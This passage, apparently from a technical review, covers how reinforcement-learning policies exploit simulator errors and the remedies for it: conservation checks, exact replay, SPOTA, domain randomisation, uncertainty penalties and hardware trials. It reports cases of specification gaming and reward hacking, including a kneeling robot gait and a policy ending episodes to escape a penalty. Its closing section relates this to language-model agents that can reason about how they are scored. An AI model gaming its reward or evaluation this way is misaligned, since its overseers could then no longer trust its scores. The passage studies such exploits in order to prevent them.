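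Watching simulated episodes can reveal behaviour that doesn't show up in averages, such as the box surfing in the hide-and-seek game. But if an exploit appears in one episode in 1,000, someone who watches 50 has about a 5% chance of seeing it.

Even a video of the right moment may not show the cause. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode from RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. A policy called LingBot-VA puts a can in a basket and lets go. Within one physics step of 4 milliseconds, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres a second, although no part of the robot is touching it. The can flies out of the basket, and RoboTwin records a failure by the policy. The video shows the can's flight but not what launched it, because the jump in speed falls between two camera frames.

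The fault was in PhysX, the physics engine. A badly chosen threshold made it report that the can and the basket's thin wall overlapped by about 2 centimetres when they weren't touching. PhysX then pushed them apart in a single step. Of LingBot-VA's 44 failures on five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 contained a false launch of this kind.

This was a simulator error rather than exploitation, since it mostly lowered the policy's score. But it sometimes helped. Nineteen successful episodes contained a launch, and ten of them failed when the researchers replayed them with the launch suppressed. In some cases the can had flown up and landed back in the basket. Nothing suggests that the policy had learned to exploit these launches.

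### Testing the physics

Some quantities should stay constant in any correct simulation. A frictionless pendulum without a motor keeps the same total energy, and the squares of the sine and cosine of an angle always add up to 1. Engineers can run the simulator, calculate these quantities at each step and look for drift.

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael automated this check in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026). They planted 15 faults in simulations of a two-link pendulum (Acrobot) and a jointed arm (Reacher). The faults included wrong masses, a missing force term and swapped sensor readings. With noise-free data, the method detected all 15, identified the violated law each time and raised no false alarm on two correct simulators. In all seven cases where a single incorrect constant caused the fault, it also identified that constant.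 With a little measurement noise, it detected 12 faults. A simpler comparison of matched runs detected all 15 even with noise, but could not identify the violated law.

This check can miss serious errors when the time step is coarse. Acrobot normally uses steps of 0.2 seconds, which makes its energy drift by about 0.36% even when every constant is correct. At that step size, the method could not trace a 30% error in the mass or length of a link. With steps of 0.05 seconds, the drift fell to 0.0004% and the method could trace an error of 0.1%.

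Shortening the time step is another way to test a suspicious policy. For the rapidly twitching body part described earlier, halving the step under Euler's method would cut the growth in energy over one second from 51-fold to about sevenfold. If a policy's advantage shrinks with a shorter step, the advantage probably came from integration error. Aljalbout and colleagues note that smaller steps generally improve accuracy but take more computing time. Smaller steps also don't correct errors in the simulator's physical parameters, such as a wrong friction coefficient.

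When changing the time step, it is safer to compare average scores than individual movements, because some systems are chaotic and tiny numerical differences in them grow quickly. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael ran different releases of a simulated double pendulum from identical starting states. The results differed by at most 2 parts in 10¹⁶ after one step, but the difference then grew tenfold every 32 steps. Someone who looked only at the end of the run might have concluded that the physics had changed.

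Checking conserved quantities is least useful for contact, where many robot exploits occur. Friction removes energy and motors add it, so there may be no simple constant to check. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael's method found no conserved quantity in two standard simulations of running and hopping robots, and they exclude contact-heavy locomotion from its scope.

Learned simulators allow a similar test. Singh checked whether the predicted joint angles changed as the predicted joint speeds implied. This check ranked some groups of simulators well, but Singh could not show that it was better than measuring prediction error eight steps ahead. The check also failed as an alarm during a run.

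A smooth training curve is poor evidence that the physics is right. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael gave Acrobot policies an extra reward calculated from the pendulum's energy. The policies learned about equally fast whether the energy formula used the correct mass or twice that mass.

### Reproducing the behaviour without the policy

When a behaviour looks suspicious, an engineer can write a short script that repeats it. If a box flies away whenever a scripted hand releases it in a certain place, the flight doesn't depend on the learned policy. A script is also easier to vary than a neural network, so the engineer can change the friction, mass or angle of release one at a time until the effect disappears.

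RoboTwin already contained such a test. Before scoring a policy on a scene, it runs a scripted demonstration that uses the exact position of every object, and it skips the scene if the demonstration fails. It skipped 22 scenes while Zhou and colleagues tested two policies on the can-and-basket task. The physics engine had thrown an object in 16 of these, and 13 of those demonstrations succeeded once the researchers suppressed the throw. The skipped scenes were good evidence of a simulator fault, but the scores did not include them.

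Zhou and colleagues also built SimuGuard, a tool that repeats a policy's episode exactly by recording the robot's commands at every physics step, rebuilding the scene and playing the commands back. The researchers can then change one setting a tenth of a second before the suspicious event. Everything up to that moment is identical, so any later difference must come from the change.

Researchers replayed 21 failed episodes of the can task that contained a launch. When they limited how fast PhysX could separate overlapping objects, 18 of the episodes succeeded. Making the can ten times heavier led to 14 successes, and giving the engine's solver more iterations led to 12. In a separate test with 300 positions of the can, the extra iterations made it fly out faster, at 16.8 metres a second instead of 8.8. More iterations could not help when the solver was correcting an overlap that did not exist.

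The researchers then corrected the threshold. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes on the five container tasks, up from 89, and none contained a launch. Its results on 39 other tasks hardly changed. The corrected simulator ranked five policies in the same order as tests on a real robot, which the original simulator had not done.

The automatic detector still needs human help, because fewer than a third of the events it flagged on two other sets of simulated tasks were real errors. Replay can test only the explanations that someone thinks to try, and it can't reveal an effect that is entirely missing from the simulator.

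A trusted controller can also serve as a script for testing a simulator. Singh's audit used a policy known to walk in a physics engine to expose faulty learned simulators.

### SPOTA compares a policy with specialists

Muratore, Gienger and Peters designed SPOTA, the algorithm behind the catapult example, to detect when a policy depends too much on the simulators it trained in. SPOTA assumes that engineers use domain randomisation.

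Let J(θ) be the average return of a policy with parameters θ over every simulator that the randomisation could produce. The *optimality gap* of a candidate policy θᶜ is how far it falls short of the best possible policy:

G(θᶜ) = max J(θ) − J(θᶜ)

Nobody can compute this average over endlessly many simulators, so SPOTA estimates the gap as follows:

1. Draw a few simulators at random, initially five, and train a *candidate* policy on them.
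2. Draw a new simulator and train a *reference* policy on it, starting from the candidate. Do this 20 times, with a different simulator each time. Later rounds use several simulators for each reference.
3. Run the candidate and each reference in the reference's own simulators, with the same starting positions and sensor noise. Subtract the candidate's return from the reference's.
4. If the candidate wins, the reference was poorly trained. Try the other references in that simulator, and count the gap as zero if none of them beats the candidate.
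5. Average the gaps. Then resample them 1,000 times to calculate an upper limit on the average with about 95% confidence.
6. Stop if the upper limit is below a threshold set in advance. Otherwise, increase the number of simulators and train a new candidate.

Suppose a reference earns 900 points in the simulator it trained in, and the candidate, which did not train in that simulator, earns 860. The estimated gap is 40 points. Because the reference has the advantage of training there, the estimate is on average larger than the true gap, and the excess equals the simulation optimisation bias. In the catapult example with 30 draws, the estimated gap was 4.97 metres of unwanted height and the true gap was 4.23 metres. The estimate shrinks on average as the number of simulators grows.

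Muratore and colleagues tested the method on two real systems. In one, motors tilt a plate to bring a ball to the centre. In the other, a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. Each 2-millisecond step earns at most 1 point. The researchers set thresholds of 50 points for the plate and 60 for the cart, and the final policies had upper limits of 46.4 and 55.1.

The researchers ran each policy 40 times on the plate and 10 times on the cart. Policies trained in a single simulator had solved both tasks in simulation but succeeded in only two trials on the real plate and none on the real cart. SPOTA's policies mostly worked on both without further training.

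These results are better evidence for domain randomisation than for SPOTA's stopping rule. Policies from EPOpt, another method that randomises the simulator, also transferred in most cases. Muratore and colleagues report no hardware trials of candidates that SPOTA rejected. Such trials would have shown whether the rule separates good policies from bad ones.

SPOTA also takes a lot of computation, since each round trains 21 policies. With the settings above, only a fifth of the simulated training goes into the policy that engineers will use. A weak training algorithm can give false reassurance, because poor references make the candidate look good. The test also doesn't measure performance on a real system outside the range of the simulators. When the cart performed worse than expected, the researchers suspected wear on its plastic gear, which no simulator included.

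### Running the policy in a second simulator

Testing a controller in a second, independent simulator can catch errors that randomising the first would not. In Singh's audit, a physics engine revealed falls that the learned simulators had missed, without putting a robot at risk.

Fusion researchers sometimes need a controller before the machine exists, which gives them another reason to use a second simulator. In *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs*, Wang, So and colleagues (2024) trained a policy for SPARC, a tokamak that had not yet begun operating. The policy had to reduce the plasma current from 8.7 million amperes to below 2 million while keeping eight quantities within limits meant to prevent disruptions.

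The researchers trained the policy in a simplified model that tracks totals and averages, such as the plasma's energy and number of fuel particles. They varied seven uncertain physical quantities during training, which took less than two hours on one graphics card because 2,048 copies ran at once. They then ran the policy in RAPTOR, a more detailed simulator that calculates how temperature and current vary between the plasma's centre and its edge.

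The policy reached its target in RAPTOR and mostly stayed within the limits. A simple fixed plan that reduced the current at the same average rate exceeded many of those limits. Near the end, the policy slightly exceeded the limit on *internal inductance*, a measure of how strongly the current is concentrated in the centre. Two other quantities briefly spiked when the plasma switched to a state that holds heat less well. Wang and colleagues attribute the spikes to RAPTOR's numerical methods. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm without another simulator.

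RAPTOR was more useful in exposing a weakness in a fixed plan that the researchers had optimised in the simplified model. In that model, the plan seemed to do about as well as the policy, but in RAPTOR it significantly exceeded the inductance limit. The researchers think a difference between the simulators probably caused this. Unlike the policy, the fixed plan couldn't respond to that difference as it appeared. The result doesn't show whether the optimisation had exploited an error in the simplified model.

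### How two simulators can agree and both be wrong

The SPARC test was less independent than it sounds. Wang and colleagues had fitted the simplified model to 336 RAPTOR simulations, so it inherited some of RAPTOR's errors. Both simulators also used the same equation for the number of fuel particles N:

dN/dt = −N / (kτ) + fuelling

Here τ is how long the plasma holds its heat, and k is how many times longer it holds its particles. The policy trained with k from 7 to 9, and the RAPTOR test used 9, a deliberately hard setting in which the particles leave most slowly. But if the real value of k were 12, or if the equation had the wrong form, the two simulators could agree perfectly and still mispredict SPARC.

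A little algebra shows why. Let T be a policy's true performance, c an error that two simulators share, and a and b their separate errors. The scores are

A = T + c + a

B = T + c + b

and the difference between them is a − b. The shared error cancels, however large it is. If a policy is truly worth 60 points, a shared omission adds 20, and the separate errors are +1 and −1, the simulators give 81 and 79. They agree to within 2 points, and both are about 20 too high.

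Training in one simulator favours policies whose scores are inflated by that simulator's errors. Testing them in a second simulator can expose only the errors that the two simulators don't share. If the shared and unshared errors are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, on average half the error in the winning score is shared and remains undetected after the second test.

Simulators with different names can share a physics engine. Zhou and colleagues found that objects fly out of containers in two sets of tasks, RoboTwin and RoboDojo, both of which run on PhysX. These false launches were rarer and slower in MuJoCo, which handles contact differently.

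Comparing releases of one simulator has the same limitation. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael compared 350 pairs of releases across 11 simulated tasks and found no change in the physics. But their test of geometric consistency found a fault in every version of Reacher they examined. The program read the fingertip's position from a slightly earlier moment than the joint angles. No comparison between those versions could have found the fault, because they all had it. The discrepancy was far too small to affect scores.

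Testing a controller in a second simulator is most informative when that simulator differs in the assumptions engineers trust least. For a walking robot, the second simulator might use a different contact model. The DIII-D plasma controller had a small error in two simulators but a much larger one on the machine. In that case, a useful difference might have been a constant offset added to the magnetic sensors.

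### Full evaluations and staged hardware tests

Taking a chip layout through the complete design process catches errors in the proxy cost, including ones nobody suspected. The process is so slow that teams usually test only a few finished candidates. They may learn that the final layout is poor but not when training stopped helping. The design software is also a model, so it can miss effects that appear only in the manufactured chip.

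The fullest test of a policy for a robot or tokamak is to run it on the machine. Engineers limit the danger by giving the policy more control in stages. On TCV, a conventional controller formed each plasma before the learned policy took over, and early tests on the HL-3 tokamak lasted a tenth of a second. Wang and colleagues propose another intermediate stage for SPARC, in which the policy generates a library of fixed plans. People could inspect each plan and test it in better simulators before using it, although a fixed plan can't respond to unexpected events.

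A few successful trials can't rule out occasional failures. If a controller succeeds ten times out of ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. After 40 successes out of 40, the upper limit is about 7%. These figures assume that the trials resemble later use. A walking robot tested only on dry floors may still rely on an error in the simulator's friction model that matters on wet ones.

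Researchers can learn more about exploitation from hardware tests when they run several policies in matched real and simulated conditions. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian and colleagues did this with LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. They scanned a laboratory in three arrangements of cardboard obstacles and copied each into Habitat, the simulator in which the robot's policies had trained. Nine policies then attempted the same journeys in the laboratory and in its copy. Each had to stop within 20 centimetres of a goal, with at most 200 actions and 40 collisions. The real trials took 40.5 hours, while the simulated ones took less than a minute.

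To measure how well the simulator predicted the real results, the researchers defined the *sim-to-real correlation coefficient*, or SRCC. If policy i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ on the robot, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all policies, then

SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²]

This is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones and about 0 if simulated scores don't help predict real ones.

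With settings close to those of a 2019 public navigation contest, the SRCC for success rate was only 0.18. Nearly every policy succeeded almost all the time in simulation, but their success on the robot varied widely. The SRCC was 0.603 for a score that gives more credit for shorter routes. On that score, 9 of the 36 pairs of policies changed order between simulation and reality.

One cause was sliding along walls, which Habitat allowed but the real robot's bump sensors prevented. Habitat also measured the distance of each slide in a straight line, even if that line passed through a wall, so a policy could appear to take a shortcut through obstacles.

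Kadian and colleagues tested the simulator with sliding on and off, each at 11 levels of noise in the robot's movements. The best combination was no sliding and no noise.

| Measure | Contest settings | Adjusted settings |
|---|---|---|
| SRCC, success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| SRCC, route score | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

The improvement is large, but the adjusted figures probably overstate it slightly. The researchers chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine policies and real trials, so their choice is open to the same selection bias as choosing a policy by its simulated score. A new set of policies would have been a fairer test.

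Sliding also looks less harmful in the individual results than in the correlations. Under contest settings, the three policies trained with sliding had an average route score of 0.77 in simulation and 0.61 on the robot, while the other six averaged 0.63 and 0.55. The scores of the policies trained with sliding fell twice as much on the robot, as one would expect if they had exploited it, but they still did slightly better there than the others. The two groups had also trained with different amounts of noise, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sliding, but it does suggest that the exploit inflated simulation scores more than it damaged navigation.

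Later studies show how much the SRCC depends on matching the simulator to the task. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found an SRCC of −0.475 between a general set of simulated tasks and real robots, but 0.895 for a simulation designed to match the real experiments. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, based on 752 real-world tasks.

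A high SRCC doesn't rule out exploitation. If a simulator added 20 points to every policy's score, the SRCC wouldn't change, so engineers also need to check the difference between simulated and real scores. The coefficient also describes only the policies that researchers have tested, and further training in the same simulator could produce a policy that exploits a new error.

### When the main cases came to light

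The table includes cases of anticipated exploitation, mismatch and simulator error, which it labels as such.

| Case | Exploited or feared | What revealed it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's swimmers | Free energy from coarse time steps | Unrealistic speed | In simulation, with no hardware planned |
| Feldt's aircraft brakes | Number overflow that hid large forces | Scores too good for the task | In simulation |
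| Hide-and-seek agents | Movement without an opposing force | Their behaviour in the game | In simulation |
| Khepera robots | Perfect turns or exaggerated noise | Trials on the robot | On hardware |
| LoCoBot navigation | Sliding along walls | Matched real and simulated trials | On hardware, after a public contest |
| Go1 running | Hip-dragging gait | Trial on the robot | On hardware |
| G1 box lifting | A box that teleported into the robot's grasp | Recordings from the real robot | On hardware |
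| ANYmal D walking | A learned simulator that failed to predict falls | A physics engine | Before hardware, in an outside audit |
| Three-photon control | Idealised quantum gates | More realistic simulated gates | Before hardware |
| TCV shape control | Errors that a stricter reward may have favoured | Comparison of discharges | On hardware |
| TCV's unreliable regions | Feared: reward from bad physics | Designers' knowledge of the simulator | Before hardware |
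| TCV rampdown | Possible reliance on a perfect wall gap | A disruption | On hardware |
| Chip placement | Mismatch: a proxy that ignores timing | The full design process | After publication |
| Willow error correction | Feared: checks that miss errors | Measured logical errors, which ruled it out in the runs tested | On hardware |
| RoboTwin containers | Simulator error: objects thrown out | Exact replay and a scripted demonstration | After publication |

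Exploitation counts as documented only if it is checked against a reference outside the simulator. For robots and tokamaks, that reference is often the machine itself, so exploits that engineers catch before hardware tests are less likely to be counted. The number of cases found on hardware is therefore not evidence that simpler, earlier checks usually fail.

Exploits caught before deployment are less likely to be published. An engineer who sees a simulated robot shoot through the floor will usually fix the bug and train again without writing about it. Dharna and colleagues write that researchers mostly share such stories informally, and 16 of the 26 accounts they collected had not been written up before. Tracey's slides on the TCV controllers, for example, do not describe how the unsuccessful policies failed.

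## What prevents exploitation, and what does it cost?

Engineers can make exploitation less rewarding by varying the simulator, correcting it, or penalising a policy for entering states where the simulator is unreliable. They can also finish training on the real system. These remedies can make a robot move more slowly, take hours of hardware time, or stop the policy from trying behaviour that would have worked.

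### Training in many simulators at once

In domain randomisation, the training program draws new simulator parameters ξ, such as masses and friction, at the start of each episode. Training then looks for the policy parameters θ with the highest average return over all these simulators:

maximise E[J(θ, ξ)]

J(θ, ξ) is the return in a simulator with parameters ξ. Engineers choose how widely ξ varies.

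The invented parcel robot shows why this can work. Its leaning gait was fast only because the simulated friction was 1.0 instead of 0.5. Suppose training now uses both values equally often.

| Gait | Speed at friction 1.0 | Speed at friction 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.0 m/s | 0.9 m/s | 0.95 m/s |
| Leaning | 1.5 m/s | 0.2 m/s, with falls | 0.85 m/s |

The leaning gait has the higher return if friction is always 1.0, but the normal gait has the higher average return across the mixture of frictions. Because training maximises the average return rather than the worst one, it would favour the leaning gait again if more than about 58% of episodes used a friction of 1.0. The protection also slows the robot if the real floor does have a friction of 1.0, since it could safely run at 1.5 metres a second there but this policy would run at 1.0.

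Randomisation doesn't help with an error that every sampled simulator shares. Suppose every simulator ignores the way motors weaken at high speed, and a gait that relies on bursts of torque at those speeds reaches 1.4 metres a second in each. Its average is also 1.4, so training picks it over slower gaits, however widely the friction varies.

In the influential *Sim-to-real transfer of robotic control with dynamics randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a robot arm to push an object to a target, entirely in simulators with randomised dynamics, and it performed about as well in reality. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without randomisation survived 95% of runs in one simulated test, compared with 91% and 94% for two policies trained with it. These scores aren't quite comparable, because the researchers also switched off randomisation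 when they tested the policy trained without it. On the real bicycle, policies trained without randomisation caused strong vibrations and instant falls.

Randomisation isn't always necessary. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) reports that a four-legged Laikago robot walked at several speeds using policies trained without randomisation. The paper recommends using it only when tests in another simulator show a clear need.

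### Random forces instead of random parameters

A simpler method keeps the simulator's parameters fixed and adds a small random force to each moving part at every time step. *Crossing the Gap* (Valassakis, Ding and Johns, 2020) compared the two methods on a Sawyer robot arm. The tasks were reaching a point, pushing a puck to a goal, and tilting a plate to slide a puck to a goal. The table gives success rates for policies without memory, first in simulation and then on the real arm.

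| Training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 100% → 19% | 100% → 19% | 100% → 0% |
| Random parameters | 99% → 62% | 55% → 33% | 40% → 0% |
| Random forces | 100% → 86% | 100% → 81% | 78% → 14% |

The researchers tuned the 7 to 13 settings for random forces in a few hours, but needed several days to tune the 31 to 67 settings for random parameters. More complex methods, which estimated the robot's physics while it moved, generally did worse.

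The result is less decisive than it looks in the table. Each real-world figure comes from 21 trials, or seven for sliding. The policy trained with random parameters succeeded in only 55% of pushes in simulation, so it did poorly partly because it had not learned the task. Valassakis and colleagues also allowed at most two rounds of adjustment after hardware tests. They conclude only that random forces did no worse than the alternatives.

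*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) repeated the comparison on TOCABI, a humanoid weighing about 100 kilograms. On a laboratory floor, policies trained with random parameters and with an extended version of random forces tracked commands about equally well. On a soft gym mat, every policy trained with random parameters fell, while some of those trained with random forces got across. Random parameters did better in a simulated test, with 94% success against 82%, but that test favoured them because it used the same parameter ranges as their training.

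The 2020 result therefore holds in its modest form, but the same study found a method that outperformed both. According to the study, changing a simulator's parameters has the same effect as adding torques to its joints, and the physics engine's equations limit which torques this can produce. For instance, no setting of mass or friction makes a rigid joint behave like a spring. When the researchers added springs to the joints in a test simulator, the average speed of policies trained with random parameters fell from 0.42 metres a second to zero.

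Their alternative generates the extra torques with a small neural network that reads the robot's state. The network is never trained, and the program gives it new random weights in every episode, so the simulator is wrong in a different way each time. Half the simulated robots receive no extra torques, which helps the policy learn a proper gait. Policies trained this way still walked at 0.36 metres a second with the springs, less than half the commanded speed, and all of them crossed the mat.

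### How wide ranges make robots cautious

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, measured the harm from varying the simulation too much. They trained policies for a two-legged robot of about 19 kilograms in one physics simulator and tested them in another, where the robot had to carry 15 kilograms or walk on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25. The narrow randomisation covered loads up to 3 kilograms and friction down to 0.4. The wide version covered loads up to 20 kilograms and friction down to 0.05, so it included both test conditions.

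| Method | Success with heavy load | Success on slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomisation | 3% | 54% |
| Wide randomisation | 0% | 0% |
| Wide randomisation, with online adaptation | 70% | 95% |
| Physics simulator fitted to data | 96% | 0% |
| Learned simulator fitted to data | 97% | 99% |

The policy trained with wide randomisation walked on its knees. This kept it stable in many simulators, but the researchers wanted an upright gait and counted kneeling as a failure. The reward penalised kneeling only weakly. At each step it subtracted 0.04 points for a body 20 centimetres too low and 0.25 for each knee on the ground, but added up to 1.5 for following the commanded speed. This looks like specification gaming. Randomisation removed the fast gaits that worked in only some simulators, and the policy learned a safe one that the reward should have penalised more.

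Online adaptation, in which the policy estimates the conditions from its recent movements, made wide randomisation usable. But with the heavy load, the robot's joints used an average of 134 watts under this policy, compared with 88 watts under the policy trained in the fitted learned simulator.

To limit the drawbacks of randomisation, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important dynamics first and then randomising only what remains uncertain. Introducing variation later in training can also help. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a humanoid's stiff ankles caused no trouble in simulation but made the real robot stumble. The researchers added rough terrain to the simulator halfway through training, so that the policy could first learn to move naturally on flat ground.

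### Correcting the simulator

*System identification* means fitting a simulator's parameters to recordings of the real machine. A program replays the recorded commands in simulation and adjusts the parameters to make the simulated states match the recorded ones, for example by minimising

Σ ‖simulated state − recorded state‖².

Fitting the simulator's parameters to recordings removes the reward for exploiting a wrong constant, provided the fit finds the right one. In the study by Dai and colleagues, the fit estimated the slippery floor's friction at 0.89 instead of 0.25, and the resulting policy failed every test there. The difficulty is general because, as Valassakis and colleagues explain, different combinations of parameters can produce the same movements. A fit can therefore match the recordings and still be wrong for a new gait.

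If the simulator's equations have the wrong form, no choice of parameters will fix it, but engineers can replace part of the simulator with a neural network. One such network, a *learned actuator model*, predicts the torque a motor will actually deliver in response to a command. Training one usually requires accurate torque sensors, which *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025) describes as often expensive and prone to noise. That study instead fitted motor parameters to the robot's movements. The real robot walked, while the simulated one gradually fell over with the default parameters and walked with the fitted ones.

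Jiang and Tan trained a simulator adversarially. A neural network sets the friction and motor strength according to the robot's state, and physics equations determine the resulting movement. A second network, the *discriminator*, learns to distinguish simulated movements from recorded ones, and the simulator receives reward when the discriminator classifies its movements as real. Researchers don't have to define a good match or pair each simulated run with a recorded one. In simulated tests, less than ten minutes of data was enough to improve a policy considerably on a soft floor. But the method also adds another optimiser, which could exploit flaws in the discriminator to earn reward without making the simulator accurate.

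Policies trained in a simple simulator can work better on a real robot than those trained in a more detailed one. Antonova and Cruciani (2017), in *Unlocking the Potential of Simulators*, trained a Baxter robot to swing a tool to a chosen angle while holding it loosely in its gripper. Their own simulator modelled only a two-part arm moving in a plane, varied the friction by 10%, and added random delays and errors to the commands. The policy trained in it succeeded in about 93% of 30 trials with the tool they had modelled, and about 83% with a tool made of a different material. Policies trained in V-REP, a general simulator with a reputation for accuracy, failed completely and dropped the tool.

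Antonova and Cruciani blame the way V-REP modelled control. Its simulated arm obeyed commands almost instantly and precisely, which the real Baxter does not. The simple simulator included delays, so it was more accurate in the respect that mattered most. Adding the same delays to V-REP would have been a fairer test of whether its extra detail was useful.

Recent studies support this narrower lesson, though none repeats the experiment. The TOCABI researchers varied the delay between command and movement in every training method they used, and every method transferred to the laboratory floor. Aljalbout and colleagues review evidence that learned models lead to better control when they are most accurate near high-scoring behaviour than when they are equally accurate everywhere. But the two-legged robot's failure on the slippery floor shows that a single wrong physical constant can still ruin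 a policy.

Recordings also need variety. Dai and colleagues trained simulators on 40,000 steps of data, varying the number of policies that produced it. On a scale where 1 is best, the final controller scored 0.15 with data from one policy, 0.42 with data from 50, and 0.90 with data from 320. The variety came from using partly trained policies, which is harder to do safely on a real machine. For the real robot, they used 20 policies and about 30 minutes of data for each condition. The resulting controllers succeeded in four of five trials with the heavy load and all five on an oiled surface, while the original policy failed every time.

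### Penalising uncertainty

Another remedy is to penalise a policy for relying on uncertain predictions, as the Robotic World Model does. *MOPO* (2020), a method for training on a fixed set of recordings, replaces the reward r with

r − λu.

Here u estimates the simulator's uncertainty, often from the disagreement among several models, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines u as the average squared distance between each model's prediction and the mean prediction.

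The choice of λ matters a great deal. Suppose a normal walk earns 1 point per step with an uncertainty of 0.2, an exploit earns 1.5 with an uncertainty of 0.9, and standing still earns 0.6 with no uncertainty.

| Behaviour | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 1.05 | 0.6 | −1.2 |
| Normal walk | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Standing still | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

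Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, found the same pattern with the ANYmal D robot. With the penalty weight λ at 0.5 or less, policies exploited the learned simulator, earning high rewards in it but failing badly in a separate evaluation. At λ = 1 the robot walked well. At 2 or more it mostly stood in place or made small, useless movements, avoiding the penalty instead of doing the task.

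Dai and colleagues found a similar optimum for their two-legged robot. They also varied how long each simulated run lasted before the program restarted from recorded data. Each figure comes from 500 test runs in a physics simulator.

| Training in the learned simulator | Success with heavy load | Success on slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty 1, runs of 2 seconds | 97% | 94% |
| No penalty | 94% | 78% |
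| Penalty 10 | 83% | 60% |
| Runs of 0.2 seconds | 91% | 87% |
| Runs of 20 seconds | 71% | 13% |

Run length mattered more than the penalty. Short runs give errors less time to build up, but they also leave out the later consequences of an action.

A policy can defeat an uncertainty penalty by finding errors that all the models share. If the exploit in the invented example had an uncertainty of only 0.1, it would beat the normal walk at every value of λ, and raising λ would increase its lead. Training would then favour errors on which the models agree. *MOPO* guarantees good results only if u is large enough wherever the simulator is wrong.

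Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found reasons to doubt that this condition holds in the simulator that Li and colleagues released. Its five predictors share most of one network, so they can't disagree about information that the shared part has lost. The program also feeds all five the same average prediction at each step, which stops their disagreement from growing as errors accumulate. When each predictor instead continued from its own output, the share of outcomes within one predicted standard deviation after 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%, still less than half of what it should be. Singh trained no policies, so the study doesn't show how much the fault matters for control.

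*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports that stronger penalties shrank the gap between simulated and measured reward but also lowered the task reward in the learned simulator. A smaller gap doesn't prove that a penalty worked, because a robot that stands still could have almost no gap.

### Ending the episode where trust runs out

*MOReL* (2020) instead sets a strict boundary between known and unknown combinations of state and action, based on how accurate the learned simulator is likely to be for each. After an unknown combination, the simulated system enters a state called HALT, which it can't leave, and the policy loses κ points. Learned-region avoidance on the TCV tokamak worked in much the same way, except that physicists set the boundary.

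A hard boundary removes all reward beyond it, including reward from good behaviour that nobody has recorded. It also fails if the policy loses too little reward by crossing it, as in Singh's earlier audit, where a policy ended its episodes to escape the uncertainty penalty. Designers therefore have to check that ordinary, competent behaviour still earns more than ending the episode early.

### Limiting force and sudden movement

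Many exploits in robot simulators rely on rapid twitching or large bursts of torque, where motor and contact models are least reliable. Engineers commonly subtract a penalty such as

w₁‖torque‖² + w₂‖change in command‖².

Li and colleagues used w₁ = 0.000025 and w₂ = 0.01. If all 12 motors apply 40 newton-metres, the torque penalty is 0.48 per step, while the reward for matching the commanded speed is at most 1. Doubling the torque raises the penalty to 1.92, so the speed reward alone can't offset the penalty for such a violent gait.

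Such penalties need no hardware data, but they also discourage quick movements that the real robot could make. They also don't stop smooth exploits. The Go1 that dragged its hip along the floor had trained with a penalty on changes in its commands. Aljalbout and colleagues describe an alternative that builds smoothness into the training algorithm, and cite a study of flying robots in which it clearly worked better than adjusting the reward.

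A policy can also come to rely on a precaution. One Khepera controller relied on exaggerated sensor noise, and some plasma policies may have relied on random actions.

### Learning on the real system

If a controller is trained further on the physical machine, its final score no longer depends on the simulator. But the machine has to withstand the attempts, and a policy that starts with the wrong behaviour may never try the right one.

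Wagenmaker and colleagues used simulation to make those attempts more informative. A policy they transferred directly from simulation had failed all six trials of pushing a puck with a real arm. They trained a set of policies in simulation to explore by moving the puck in many different ways, and ran these on the real arm. Making useful contact with a puck takes less precision than pushing it to a goal, so these policies worked despite the simulator's errors. A new policy trained on the data from these runs succeeded in all six trials.

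Under certain conditions, this approach provably avoids the exponential number of real episodes that random exploration can require. One condition is that the simulator must be close enough to reality for the exploring policies to reach the situations that matter. The reward on the real machine must also measure what the designers want, because training on hardware can't correct a faulty reward.

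## What do these cases suggest about more capable agents?

Most of the controllers described so far are small networks that learned one task. Larger models and language-model agents also learn from imperfect scores. Some experiments found that more capable learners exploited those scores more, while others found that they exploited them less, because greater ability helps a model do the task properly. The biggest difference is that a language-model agent can reason about how people score it, which a walking policy can't.

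### Do stronger optimisers exploit more?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this directly in four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to an epidemic, managing blood sugar in diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these tasks, each a plausible substitute for a true reward that they didn't use in training. They trained networks of different sizes on each flawed reward, with the largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and measured both the flawed and the true reward.

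In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of these, it fell suddenly because the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour once the network reached a certain size.

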